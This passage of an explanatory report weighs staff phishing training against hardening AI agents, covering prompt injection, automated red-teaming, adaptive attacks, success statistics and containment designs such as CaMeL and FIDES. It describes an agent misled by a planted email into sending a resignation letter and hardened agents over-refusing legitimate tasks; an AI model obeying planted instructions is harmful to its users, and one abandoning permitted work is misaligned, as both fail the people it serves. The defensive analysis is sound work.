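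If training had reduced clicks by 10%, the company could have expected 0.9 infections instead of one. Without the filter, the same click rate would have led to about 500 clicks and 36 infections. Without the updates, all 14 clicks would have caused infections. Security keys would have made no difference, because the attack didn't need a password, so an employer shouldn't spend its whole technical budget on login security. Staff did what the software couldn't by reporting 25 of the emails, which was the first sign that the attack had passed the filter.

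### What the invoice leaves out

Simulated phishing takes staff time to buy, though it looks cheap because the supplier runs it and most lessons are short. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) measured the work of buying it at a European company with more than 30,000 employees, which the paper calls TruckCorp. One researcher worked in the company's security division for five months and recorded who spent time on the purchase.

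The company's staff spent at least 1,794.5 hours, worth €54,245 at estimated salaries, choosing a supplier. The project team accounted for 1,566 of those hours. Lawyers, network administrators, the works council and 13 other groups supplied the rest. The €54,245 excludes the cost of running the simulations and the price of the product itself, which the study gives as six figures in one place and high five figures in another.

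For a company this large, €54,245 is less than €2 per employee, far below the cost of an hour's course. Choosing a supplier of security keys would also take staff time, which the study didn't measure. Its help desk evidence suggests a much larger cost. TruckCorp abandoned an earlier pilot in which about 500 users generated about 500 tickets a month, most or all of them false alarms that staff had to process by hand.

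At that rate, our firm of 10,000 would get 120,000 tickets a year. If each took five minutes, they would cost $400,000, as much as the annual course. The rate would probably fall after the first months. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, software also cut the reports needing human attention by about 90%. A firm should therefore have that software working before it sends the first fake email.

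Stress and lost trust are harder to price. In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff of a manufacturing company just after they had clicked on a fake phishing email or reported it. The 309 who had clicked rated their stress at 5.40 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.39 for the 99 who had reported it. Those who had clicked were also less confident that they could deal with phishing (3.56 compared with 4.1 out of 5).

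The campaign may have raised stress among people who clicked, as the researchers conclude, but the effect looks small. These people rated their stress after the click slightly below the 5.50 they gave for an average working day, while people who reported the email rated theirs well below their usual 4.81. When asked directly about the change, people who clicked said they felt slightly more stressed than before, and people who reported the email said they felt slightly less. Much of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect the reporters' satisfaction at having passed. Nobody measured confidence beforehand, so the people who clicked may already have been less confident. Only 5.4% of those eligible answered the survey.

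A few reactions were severe, and one employee wrote of feeling worthless within the company. Such cases can be hard to see in an average, but an employer that sends fake emails to thousands of people should expect some.

Eight of the 21 employees interviewed thought colleagues shouldn't talk about the campaign while it was running, because that would spoil the test. But in a real attack, an employer wants people to warn each other immediately. CREST's *Phishing your staff* adds that secret simulations make people feel watched and lead them to see the security team as an enemy, when they should be going to it for help.

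### Why employers keep buying training

Many employers have to spend some of the money on training. New York's financial regulator and the payment-card standard require training every year, American health care organisations must run a training programme for staff, and insurers ask about it. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, requires Google to run phishing tests every year, according to Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024).

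TruckCorp's reasons for training employees were partly commercial. Its leaders ordered phishing simulations after malware got in through an email at Christmas 2019, but its customers also demanded training. Part of the company was also certified under ISO 27001, an international security standard, which the company understood to require regular training. Brunken and colleagues conclude that meeting outside standards was a major incentive, and a stronger one than helping employees learn.

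If a contract that earns $500,000 a year requires the $400,000 course, the firm should run the course even if it prevents no phishing. If the requirement doesn't specify a length, the firm can still shorten the course. Cutting it from an hour to 20 minutes would save about $267,000 a year, more than the keys cost.

Training also produces numbers that a security chief can report to the board, such as a 98% completion rate or a one-third fall in the click rate. The break-ins that a login system prevented are harder to present. TruckCorp's security staff hoped that figures from the simulations would win them more attention and money from senior management. ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* quotes an NCSC researcher's objection that "You can get any result you want by adjusting the emails you send out".

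The staff time a course takes often comes from departments that didn't choose it. At TruckCorp, the project team expected other departments to review the teaching material on top of their normal work, and many of the decision-makers never did. A narrow majority of the company's information security board preferred one supplier, but the project team chose the other because it caused fewer technical problems. Buying simulations and courses together was cheaper than buying them separately, so TruckCorp bought both. It ended up with four training platforms, and staff in some departments had to use all four.

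Suppliers benefit when buyers look only at the price. The suppliers competing for TruckCorp's business left the company to check the translations, find suitable emails and work out how to handle the extra tickets. They promised to add missing features later. None met all the company's requirements, and someone involved suggested giving up. But the leadership had decided to buy before anyone studied the market, so the team chose the least bad product.

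### What the NCSC, Google and training companies recommend

The NCSC supports teaching people about phishing but thinks organisations rely on it too much. It warns that focusing on whether users can spot fake emails risks wasting time and money without improving security, because people who examined every message in depth would have no time for their jobs. It recommends four layers of defence: keeping phishing emails away from users, helping users report the ones that arrive, limiting the harm from those nobody notices, and responding quickly.

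The NCSC says that punishing employees for clicking on a simulated phishing email from their employer starts to resemble entrapment, and that employees who fear for their jobs won't report mistakes. It tells organisations to consult their HR department first. The agency announced in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) that it would begin recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them, and a second login check elsewhere.

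Google's security team goes further and wants to end surprise phishing tests. It says FedRAMP's guidance makes companies switch off or bypass their technical defences so that the fake emails reach employees. The results therefore overstate the real risk, and a company may forget to remove the exemption afterwards, leaving a gap for attackers. Tests also send the incident response team thousands of needless reports and make employees feel tricked.

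The team says phishing-resistant logins and similar defences are why Google "hasn't had to seriously worry about password phishing in nearly a decade." Google sells security keys, so it has an interest in this argument. It also has a larger engineering budget than almost any other employer, and a firm with dozens of old applications might take years to reach the same position.

Training companies reply that employees value the exercises. KnowBe4, which sells courses and simulations, reports in *Breaking the Stigma* that an average of 90% of the employees it surveyed in several countries found the exercises useful. An independent survey by Schöps and colleagues also found support, with 83.6% of the employees who answered its open questions calling the campaign effective, including most of those who had clicked.

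These surveys are fair evidence that many people don't resent simulations, which counts against the gloomier claims about trust. But they don't show that simulations reduce losses, because people who take a course can't easily tell whether they would have clicked without it. KnowBe4 itself supplied the annual course that had no measurable effect at UC San Diego Health, according to Ho and colleagues.

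Defenders of training can also cite the Korean correlation between more training time and fewer incidents, but their best argument is that some attacks will get past every technical control, and someone then has to notice them. The NCSC and Google both accept this. Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly* does too, and it emphasises reports over clicks because the number of people who clicked matters little early in an attack, while a report tells the security team what to look for. The two sides therefore agree on teaching people to report phishing, and disagree mainly about whether tricking them is a good way to do it.

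### Instruction worth paying for

Google proposes replacing surprise phishing tests with a phishing fire drill. The security team sends an email that says it is a drill, describes what a real phishing email might ask for, and tells the recipient how to report it. The recipient completes the drill by reporting the email. The company can then give its auditors the number of people who finished and the time until the first report.

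If the drill takes five minutes, it costs our firm about $33,000 a year. It can show whether people know which button to press, but not whether they would notice a disguised attack. The NCSC adds that reporting should be quick, that people should hear what happened as a result, and that they need another way to report if an attacker has taken over their computer.

Staff who pay invoices or reset logins need different instruction. The NCSC recommends making sure they know the normal procedure for these tasks, so that they notice unusual requests. It also recommends confirming every important emailed request by a second route, such as a phone call. Training 200 of these employees for two hours a year would cost $16,000 annually. The FBI's figures put the average loss from a business email compromise at $123,000, so the training would pay for itself if it prevented one case every seven or eight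 years. No trial has shown that it would, but it would need to prevent far smaller losses than a course for all staff to cover its cost.

Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues in which employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years had to take intensive training. They still failed more often than other employees in the next five simulations. They might have done even worse without the course, but the result gives an employer little reason to pay for longer training for the people who click most often. The money may be better spent on tighter limits on what those employees' accounts can do.

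The security team needs practice too. The NCSC advises organisations to decide in advance who will force a password reset and who will remove malicious software, and to rehearse the plan. It offers a free rehearsal exercise called Exercise in a Box. Two half-day rehearsals a year for 20 people would cost our firm about $6,400.

The drill, the specialist training and the rehearsals cost about $56,000 a year, and the keys bring the total to $216,000. If a regulator also requires an annual course for everybody, a 20-minute version would add $133,000. The firm would then spend about $350,000 a year before suppliers' fees and support, which is less than the cost of the staff time for the original one-hour course.

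## Can an AI model be trained to resist manipulation well enough to rely on?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can read email, browse the web or operate software on someone's behalf. Like an employee, it reads messages from strangers, and an attacker can write one to mislead it. Much like an employer, its developer can train the model to resist manipulation (model hardening) or use controls outside the model to limit what data it can reach and what actions it can take (system hardening).

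### How planted text redirects an agent

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI model reads so that the model will follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI produced a harmless example while testing the agent in its web browser, Atlas. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, an automated attacker put an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the agent was later supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, it went through the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

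An employee would know that a stranger's email can't decide whether she resigns, but a model has no firm boundary between instructions it should follow and text it should only read. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of each email it opens all reach it as one sequence of text, and it works out what to do next from the whole sequence. A developer can add markers to show that the email came from outside, but the model has only learned to give those markers weight and isn't forced to obey them.

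Databases have a similar problem with a better solution. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection gives false comfort. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* explains that language models, which the NCSC calls "inherently confusable", don't enforce any real separation between instructions and data.

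Users often want a model to follow some of the instructions in a document, so a developer can't prevent manipulation by training it to ignore them all. A user may ask an agent to install a program using the guide on a web page, or to do what a colleague's email requests. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and it will sometimes be wrong. A hardware security key avoids that problem because it only has to check whether two addresses match.

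### How developers harden a model

Model hardening usually repeats three steps.

1. Developers generate planted texts that make the current model do something its user didn't ask for.
2. They put those texts into practice tasks and train the model on them, rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instructions.
3. They attack the improved model, collect whatever still works, and train again.

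A machine can produce many more attacks than people can write. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that is itself a model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so it improves with practice much as a human attacker would.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from a web page or an email has no authority. Developers create conflicts between these sources and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. This makes the boundary between instructions and data clearer, but the ranking is a learned tendency, so the model may not always follow it.

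OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. It also resisted 99.79% of attacks planted in outside material, up from 96.23%. The share of these planted attacks that worked fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Red, the same automated approach it uses in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

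Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH that compared two automated attack tools. One tool, PISmith, succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked 19 of 40 tasks for the copy trained on the larger collection and 11 of 40 for the copy trained on the smaller one.

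With only 40 tasks, that gap could be due to chance. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four comparisons. They think the tools found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them, so the model practised against thousands of versions of the same few attacks and never became familiar with others. Trainers who taught users to distrust numeric web addresses had a similar problem when phishers moved on to misspelled names.

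The researchers' own tool gives its attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. On the same 40 tasks, attackers who rewrote their texts about 250 times succeeded on at most four against any of the three models tested this way. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks succeeded on all of them against one of the models before training, so the improvement was large.

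### What the 2026 tests found

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, supplies attacks to several developers. One set contains 1,130 attacks that people devised during a competition and that worked against several models. These attacks stay the same whichever model is being tested, whereas an adaptive attacker studies a defence and adjusts the attack to it.

The table gives results from the university research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, which are the test reports developers publish with new models. Anthropic's July 2026 figures for its Claude Opus 5 model are with extended reasoning turned on and outside safeguards turned off.

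| Model and test | Attacker | Tries | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks | Fixed | 1 | 0.2% of the time |
| Claude Opus 5, same attacks | Fixed | 15 | 2.0% of the time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | Fixed | 15 | 20.0% of the time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger set of 1,810 attacks | Fixed | 15 | 27.0% of the time |
| GPT-6 Astra, the larger set | Fixed | 15 | 8.5% of the time |
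| Claude Opus 5, writing software | Adaptive, tuned on earlier models | 200 | In 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer screen | Adaptive | 200 | In 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, browsing the web | Adaptive | 10 | In 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Three models hardened by the university researchers | Adaptive | About 250 | In at most 4 of 40 scenarios |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on the other, so the larger set seems to be harder. The safeguards also differed. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested its own models without them and its competitors' models as the public receives them.

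More capable models aren't always more resistant to manipulation. In the browser test, attackers succeeded on 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but on only 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A company that switches its agent to a more capable model could therefore make the agent easier to deceive.

Most of these results come from companies testing their own products. *FrontierBreach*, by the outside firm PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every developer, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. The models also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic released Claude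 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The calculation for an attacker who needs only one of many employees to click also applies to an attacker who can try many times against one agent. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

A model that resists 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once against someone who can try 100 times. To keep the chance of any attack succeeding below 1% over 100 attempts, each attempt would need to have about a 0.01% chance of success, or one in 10,000.

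Real attempts aren't independent, which helps the defender. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that strong attacks on a Claude model from late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the calculation above would have predicted 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The measured 63% matches the earlier calculated figure only by coincidence. VentureBeat reports the same three figures but says they came from adaptive attacks on coding tasks, whereas The Decoder describes a general benchmark.

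The results for Opus 5 suggest why the calculation overestimates the risk. When the model operated a computer screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the scenarios well. A company using the agent usually has no way to find out whether its own work resembles the one weak scenario.

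The trend is still encouraging. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen. In a similar test five months later, they succeeded in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5, or 7%.

### When the attacker moves second

Attackers can study a defence once it is released and change their attacks while the defence stays the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. A defence that stops the attacks its designers knew about can therefore still fail against someone who is trying to defeat it.

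Anthropic cites their paper when it warns that testing with a fixed collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5, fixed attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time when given 15 tries, while the adaptive attacker succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios when given 200. Some of that difference comes from the extra tries and the different tasks. But the adaptive attacker had practised on earlier models, and one that practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

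A perfect score can also mean that the test has become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. A few months later, Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The newer model may have been worse, but a stronger attacker or harder tasks would also explain the difference. Anthropic has stopped reporting one older benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score, and OpenAI has dropped two for similar reasons.

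Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and may get caught if they send it 200 suspicious emails. Both points are fair, so the result of 13 in 40 is a poor estimate of what would happen in an ordinary office. They are less reassuring when the company uses a popular product, because the attacker can buy access to the same product, practise privately, and send the target only the email that worked.

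### Does Herley's objection apply?

Herley objected to security advice because it takes time from everyone who follows it. A developer pays once to harden a model against manipulation, and every copy benefits without its user having to learn anything.

Suppose hardening a model costs $10 million and 100 million people use it, which comes to 10 cents per user. At the $14.50 an hour that Herley used for people's time, a lesson would have to take each user less than 25 seconds to cost no more than that. The $10 million is an invented figure, and the developer has to repeat some of the work for each new model. But even if hardening cost ten times as much, the equivalent lesson could last only about four minutes.

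A model also receives all of its training, whereas staff in San Diego left most of their lessons unfinished. What people learn from security training tends to fade within months, but a model's training stays in place until the developer changes the model. A model also isn't rushed, as staff are when they read email before a meeting, although a long or unusual task may still lead to mistakes.

The measured effects of training models are also much larger than those of training users. Training in San Diego prevented at most an eighth of clicks. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of coding attacks that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, a reduction of 92%. The two models differ in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the university research compared the same models before and after training and also found a large improvement. Herley complained that nobody had measured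 the benefit of security advice, but developers can measure how well hardening works in an afternoon, at least against the attacks they know how to make.

His objection also applies when a hardened model refuses legitimate work. According to Help Net Security, agents trained by standard methods can learn to quit whenever something in the data looks suspicious. That stops the attack but leaves the task unfinished. If an office worker gives an agent 20 tasks a day and it wrongly abandons 1% of them, finishing those by hand at five minutes each would take more than three and a half hours a year. Like using a long password, this takes extra effort, and users may likewise avoid it by switching to a less cautious agent.

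Training doesn't have to cause refusals. In the university research, one hardened model finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. The gain is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of a loss. A separate filter called PromptGuard interfered more with tasks because it throws out any document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more attempts than the new training did, but the agent completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.

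### One flaw, many copies

The largest difference between employees and models is that copies of a model share the same weaknesses, which puts models at a disadvantage. The same email fools some employees and not others, but an attack that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on others doing similar work. Anthropic points out that a single piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a target.

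If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 2% chance of falling for a certain email, about 20 will. If the email instead goes to 1,000 copies of one agent, and there is a 2% chance that it exploits a flaw in the model, the average is also 20. But in this simplified case, there is a 98% chance that no copies are compromised and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are. Real copies behave less uniformly, because they have different tasks and their responses are partly random. Still, a company that could absorb 20 compromised accounts might not survive 1,000 at once.

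A shared flaw also removes a safeguard that employees provide for each other. Lain and colleagues found that when a phishing email reaches many employees, a few usually report it quickly. If an email fools every copy of an agent, none of them will raise the alarm, and the attack will go undetected until someone notices what the agents did.

On the other hand, a developer can repair every copy of a model at once. After OpenAI found the attack that produced the resignation letter, it trained an updated agent against similar ones. The new version detected the planted instructions and told the user about them, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. No employer could train all its staff that quickly or be so sure that they had learned the lesson. The repair helps less if a criminal finds the flaw before the developer does.

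### Can anyone solve it completely?

The NCSC doubts that training can make a model resist manipulation reliably. In a post that Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates to 8 December 2025, the agency warned that prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection and harder to counteract. It thinks the problem might never be properly mitigated, and that organisations should manage the risk through how they design, build and operate their systems. Its reason is that as long as a model reads instructions and data together, better training can make it confuse the two less often but can't guarantee that it never will.

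OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The company is more hopeful about making attacks rare and expensive. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* reports that OpenAI expects to reduce the risk over time by finding attacks early, training against them and adding safeguards around the model.

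Anthropic has also been cautious, writing of an earlier browser agent that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Particle News reports that Google likewise sees the risk as one for the whole industry and favours several layers of defence that developers keep testing. These companies all sell AI products and would benefit from announcing a solution, so their doubts deserve some weight.

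The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the most optimistic reading, citing a test in which attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. But Anthropic got that result with safeguards outside the model turned on. One inspects incoming text for planted instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Even with the safeguards, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

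The NCSC and the developers expressed their doubts in 2025 or about models from that year. Attacks succeed much less often now, but the structural reason for those doubts hasn't changed. A company doesn't need a complete solution before it relies on an agent, just as it doesn't need employees who never make mistakes, but it does need to know how often attacks will succeed and how much harm each success will do.

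Consider a firm where 10,000 agents each read 50 emails a day for 220 days a year. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a prompt injection and 0.5% of those succeed, close to the rate for each attempt against Opus 5 in the coding and screen tests. Attackers would then succeed

10,000 × 50 × 220 × 0.0001 × 0.005 = 55 times a year.

If each successful attack wastes an hour of someone's time, at $40 an hour, the firm loses $2,200 a year and can rely on the model without much worry. If each one costs $123,000, the average for a business email compromise, the firm loses about $6.8 million a year. The same model is therefore good enough for the first job but not the second. Anthropic considers agents most dangerous when they can both read private data and act for the user, and the NCSC advises designers to focus on limiting an agent's actions rather than just trying to keep malicious text away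 from it.

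## When is it better to restrict the system around the model?

A hardware security key protects an employee who has already believed a phishing email, because the key won't sign a login request from the wrong web address. System hardening protects an AI agent in a similar way. Designers expect planted text to fool the model sometimes, so they put the protection in ordinary software, where the wording of the text has no effect. For example, an agent with no tool for paying invoices can't pay an attacker even if an email misleads it.

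*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, compares the model to a program running on a computer. An operating system checks programs' requests to open files or use the network and refuses those they have no permission to make, so it doesn't rely on programs behaving well. The researchers want designers to distrust the model in the same way. A model that resists manipulation helps the other defences, but the researchers think security shouldn't depend on it alone.

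### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of the strictest designs of this kind. Suppose Priya tells her assistant, "Send Tom the document he asked for in his last email." A stranger has sent her a message under Tom's name, with a hidden instruction to forward her whole inbox to an outside address. An ordinary agent would choose its next action based on everything it had read, including the stranger's message, so it might obey the hidden instruction.

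CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model sees only Priya's request and a description of the available tools. Before anything opens the inbox, it writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
message  = latest_email(sender = "Tom")
name     = ask_reader("Which document does he want?", message)
document = open_document(name)
send_email(to = contacts["Tom"], attachment = document)
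```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It stores the email under the label "message", and the planning model never receives its contents. At the second line, it passes the text to the other model, the quarantined model, which can process the text and return an answer but has no tools.

The hidden instruction may well fool the quarantined model. But the program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the quarantined model can't add one. It can only give a wrong answer to the question about the document. This design restores the separation between commands and data that protects databases from SQL injection.

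A wrong answer could still do harm, for example by naming the salary file instead of the budget. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against the security rules before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). If Tom isn't a permitted reader of the salary file, the interpreter refuses to send it to him. If Priya had asked the assistant to use the address in the email, the stranger could have supplied his own, but he wouldn't be a permitted reader either. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered addresses and file names as examples of what these checks block.

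If Tom may read both files, no rule stops him from getting the wrong one. The checks also depend on someone having correctly recorded who may read what.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models, from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One agent received the request and delegated parts of it to others. Across 949 attacks on each model, CaMeL lowered the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, although the researchers warn that an adaptive attacker might do better.

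CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some, an agent couldn't find readings for the requested dates and returned readings for other dates, and the program continued anyway.

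One of these researchers had also worked on CaMeL. A team with a rival design, and so the opposite interest, found a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival design completed 59. Some of that difference may come from the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after describing the exact format of every tool's output, since the planning model has to write code to handle output it hasn't seen.

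CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task, using the older GPT-4o. (Tokens are fragments of text, and developers charge by the token.) If an unprotected task costs two cents, the protected one costs less than six, and the difference is about three seconds' pay for an employee earning $40 an hour. Failed tasks cost far more. If an agent fails 13 more tasks in every 100 and someone needs five minutes to finish each by hand, that adds more than an hour of work.

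### Simpler restrictions

Many jobs don't need a whole program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing through planted text |
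| Plan, then execute | The agent commits to a list of actions before reading any outside data | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Get that one document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model has tools, and another reads untrusted text | Change the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program handles |
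| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the data used for the reply |

Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can't make the assistant open other files. An attacker can still get the malicious file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

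The action selector is safer still but much less flexible. A furniture shop's chatbot could use one to look up an order or direct a customer to the password page, but it couldn't help with a reasonable request that its designers hadn't foreseen.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a test that a company can apply without new software. An agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three properties in any session: it reads untrusted material, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. Priya's assistant has all three. Her employer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private files, or let it send email only to trusted recipients. If the job needs all three, Meta recommends that a person or some other reliable check approve what the agent does.

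Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent more freedom than CaMeL. The model chooses its actions one at a time while the system tracks whether anything untrusted has entered the text the model is working from. Once that happens, the system can refuse consequential actions, such as sending email outside the company. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model and has a quarantined model extract answers from it in a fixed format, such as a yes or a number, which leaves an attacker little room to write an instruction.

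With suitable rules enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with a stronger reasoning model. When the researchers turned the rules off, practical attacks got through, so dividing the work between models isn't enough, and someone still has to write the rules.

### Asking the user to approve each action

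The easiest restriction to build is to make the agent stop and ask the user for permission before each action. But this returns the burden to the user, who has to judge whether an unfamiliar action is safe while trying to get something else done.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Most of these requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

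In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative. Even so, the decline during a session fits the idea that people have a limited compliance budget.

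A developer who answers 100 permission requests a day, at five seconds each, spends about 31 hours a year on them. Many users avoid the effort, as employees did with password rules. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

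Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a separate AI classifier review each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It takes much less of the user's time, but it can block safe actions or allow dangerous ones. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, include a refusal, and the announcement doesn't include how many were mistaken.

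Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Approval may work better when requests are rare and users know enough to answer them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting a task, though many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security. CaMeL also writes its program before the agent acts, so a user could approve one program instead of 20 separate steps. Meta still lists users blindly confirming warnings as one way its own rule can fail.

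### What restrictions miss

CaMeL and similar designs protect an agent's choice of actions much better than the content it produces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't make the assistant email anyone else, but it can change what the boss reads. If the message says that the user has approved a payment, the boss may make it. An agent that only answers questions has the same problem, because a planted review can change its recommendation.

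Open-ended tasks are harder to restrict. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent can't plan its actions until it has read the list, so the list has to influence what it does. Anyone else who can add to the list can therefore influence the agent too.

Agents that operate a computer screen face a similar difficulty because they normally look at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

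The design was tested on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had completed without restrictions. The restricted agent completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62, or 57%, within five attempts. An ordinary user gets the first-attempt rate unless something can identify the successful attempt. The restricted agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

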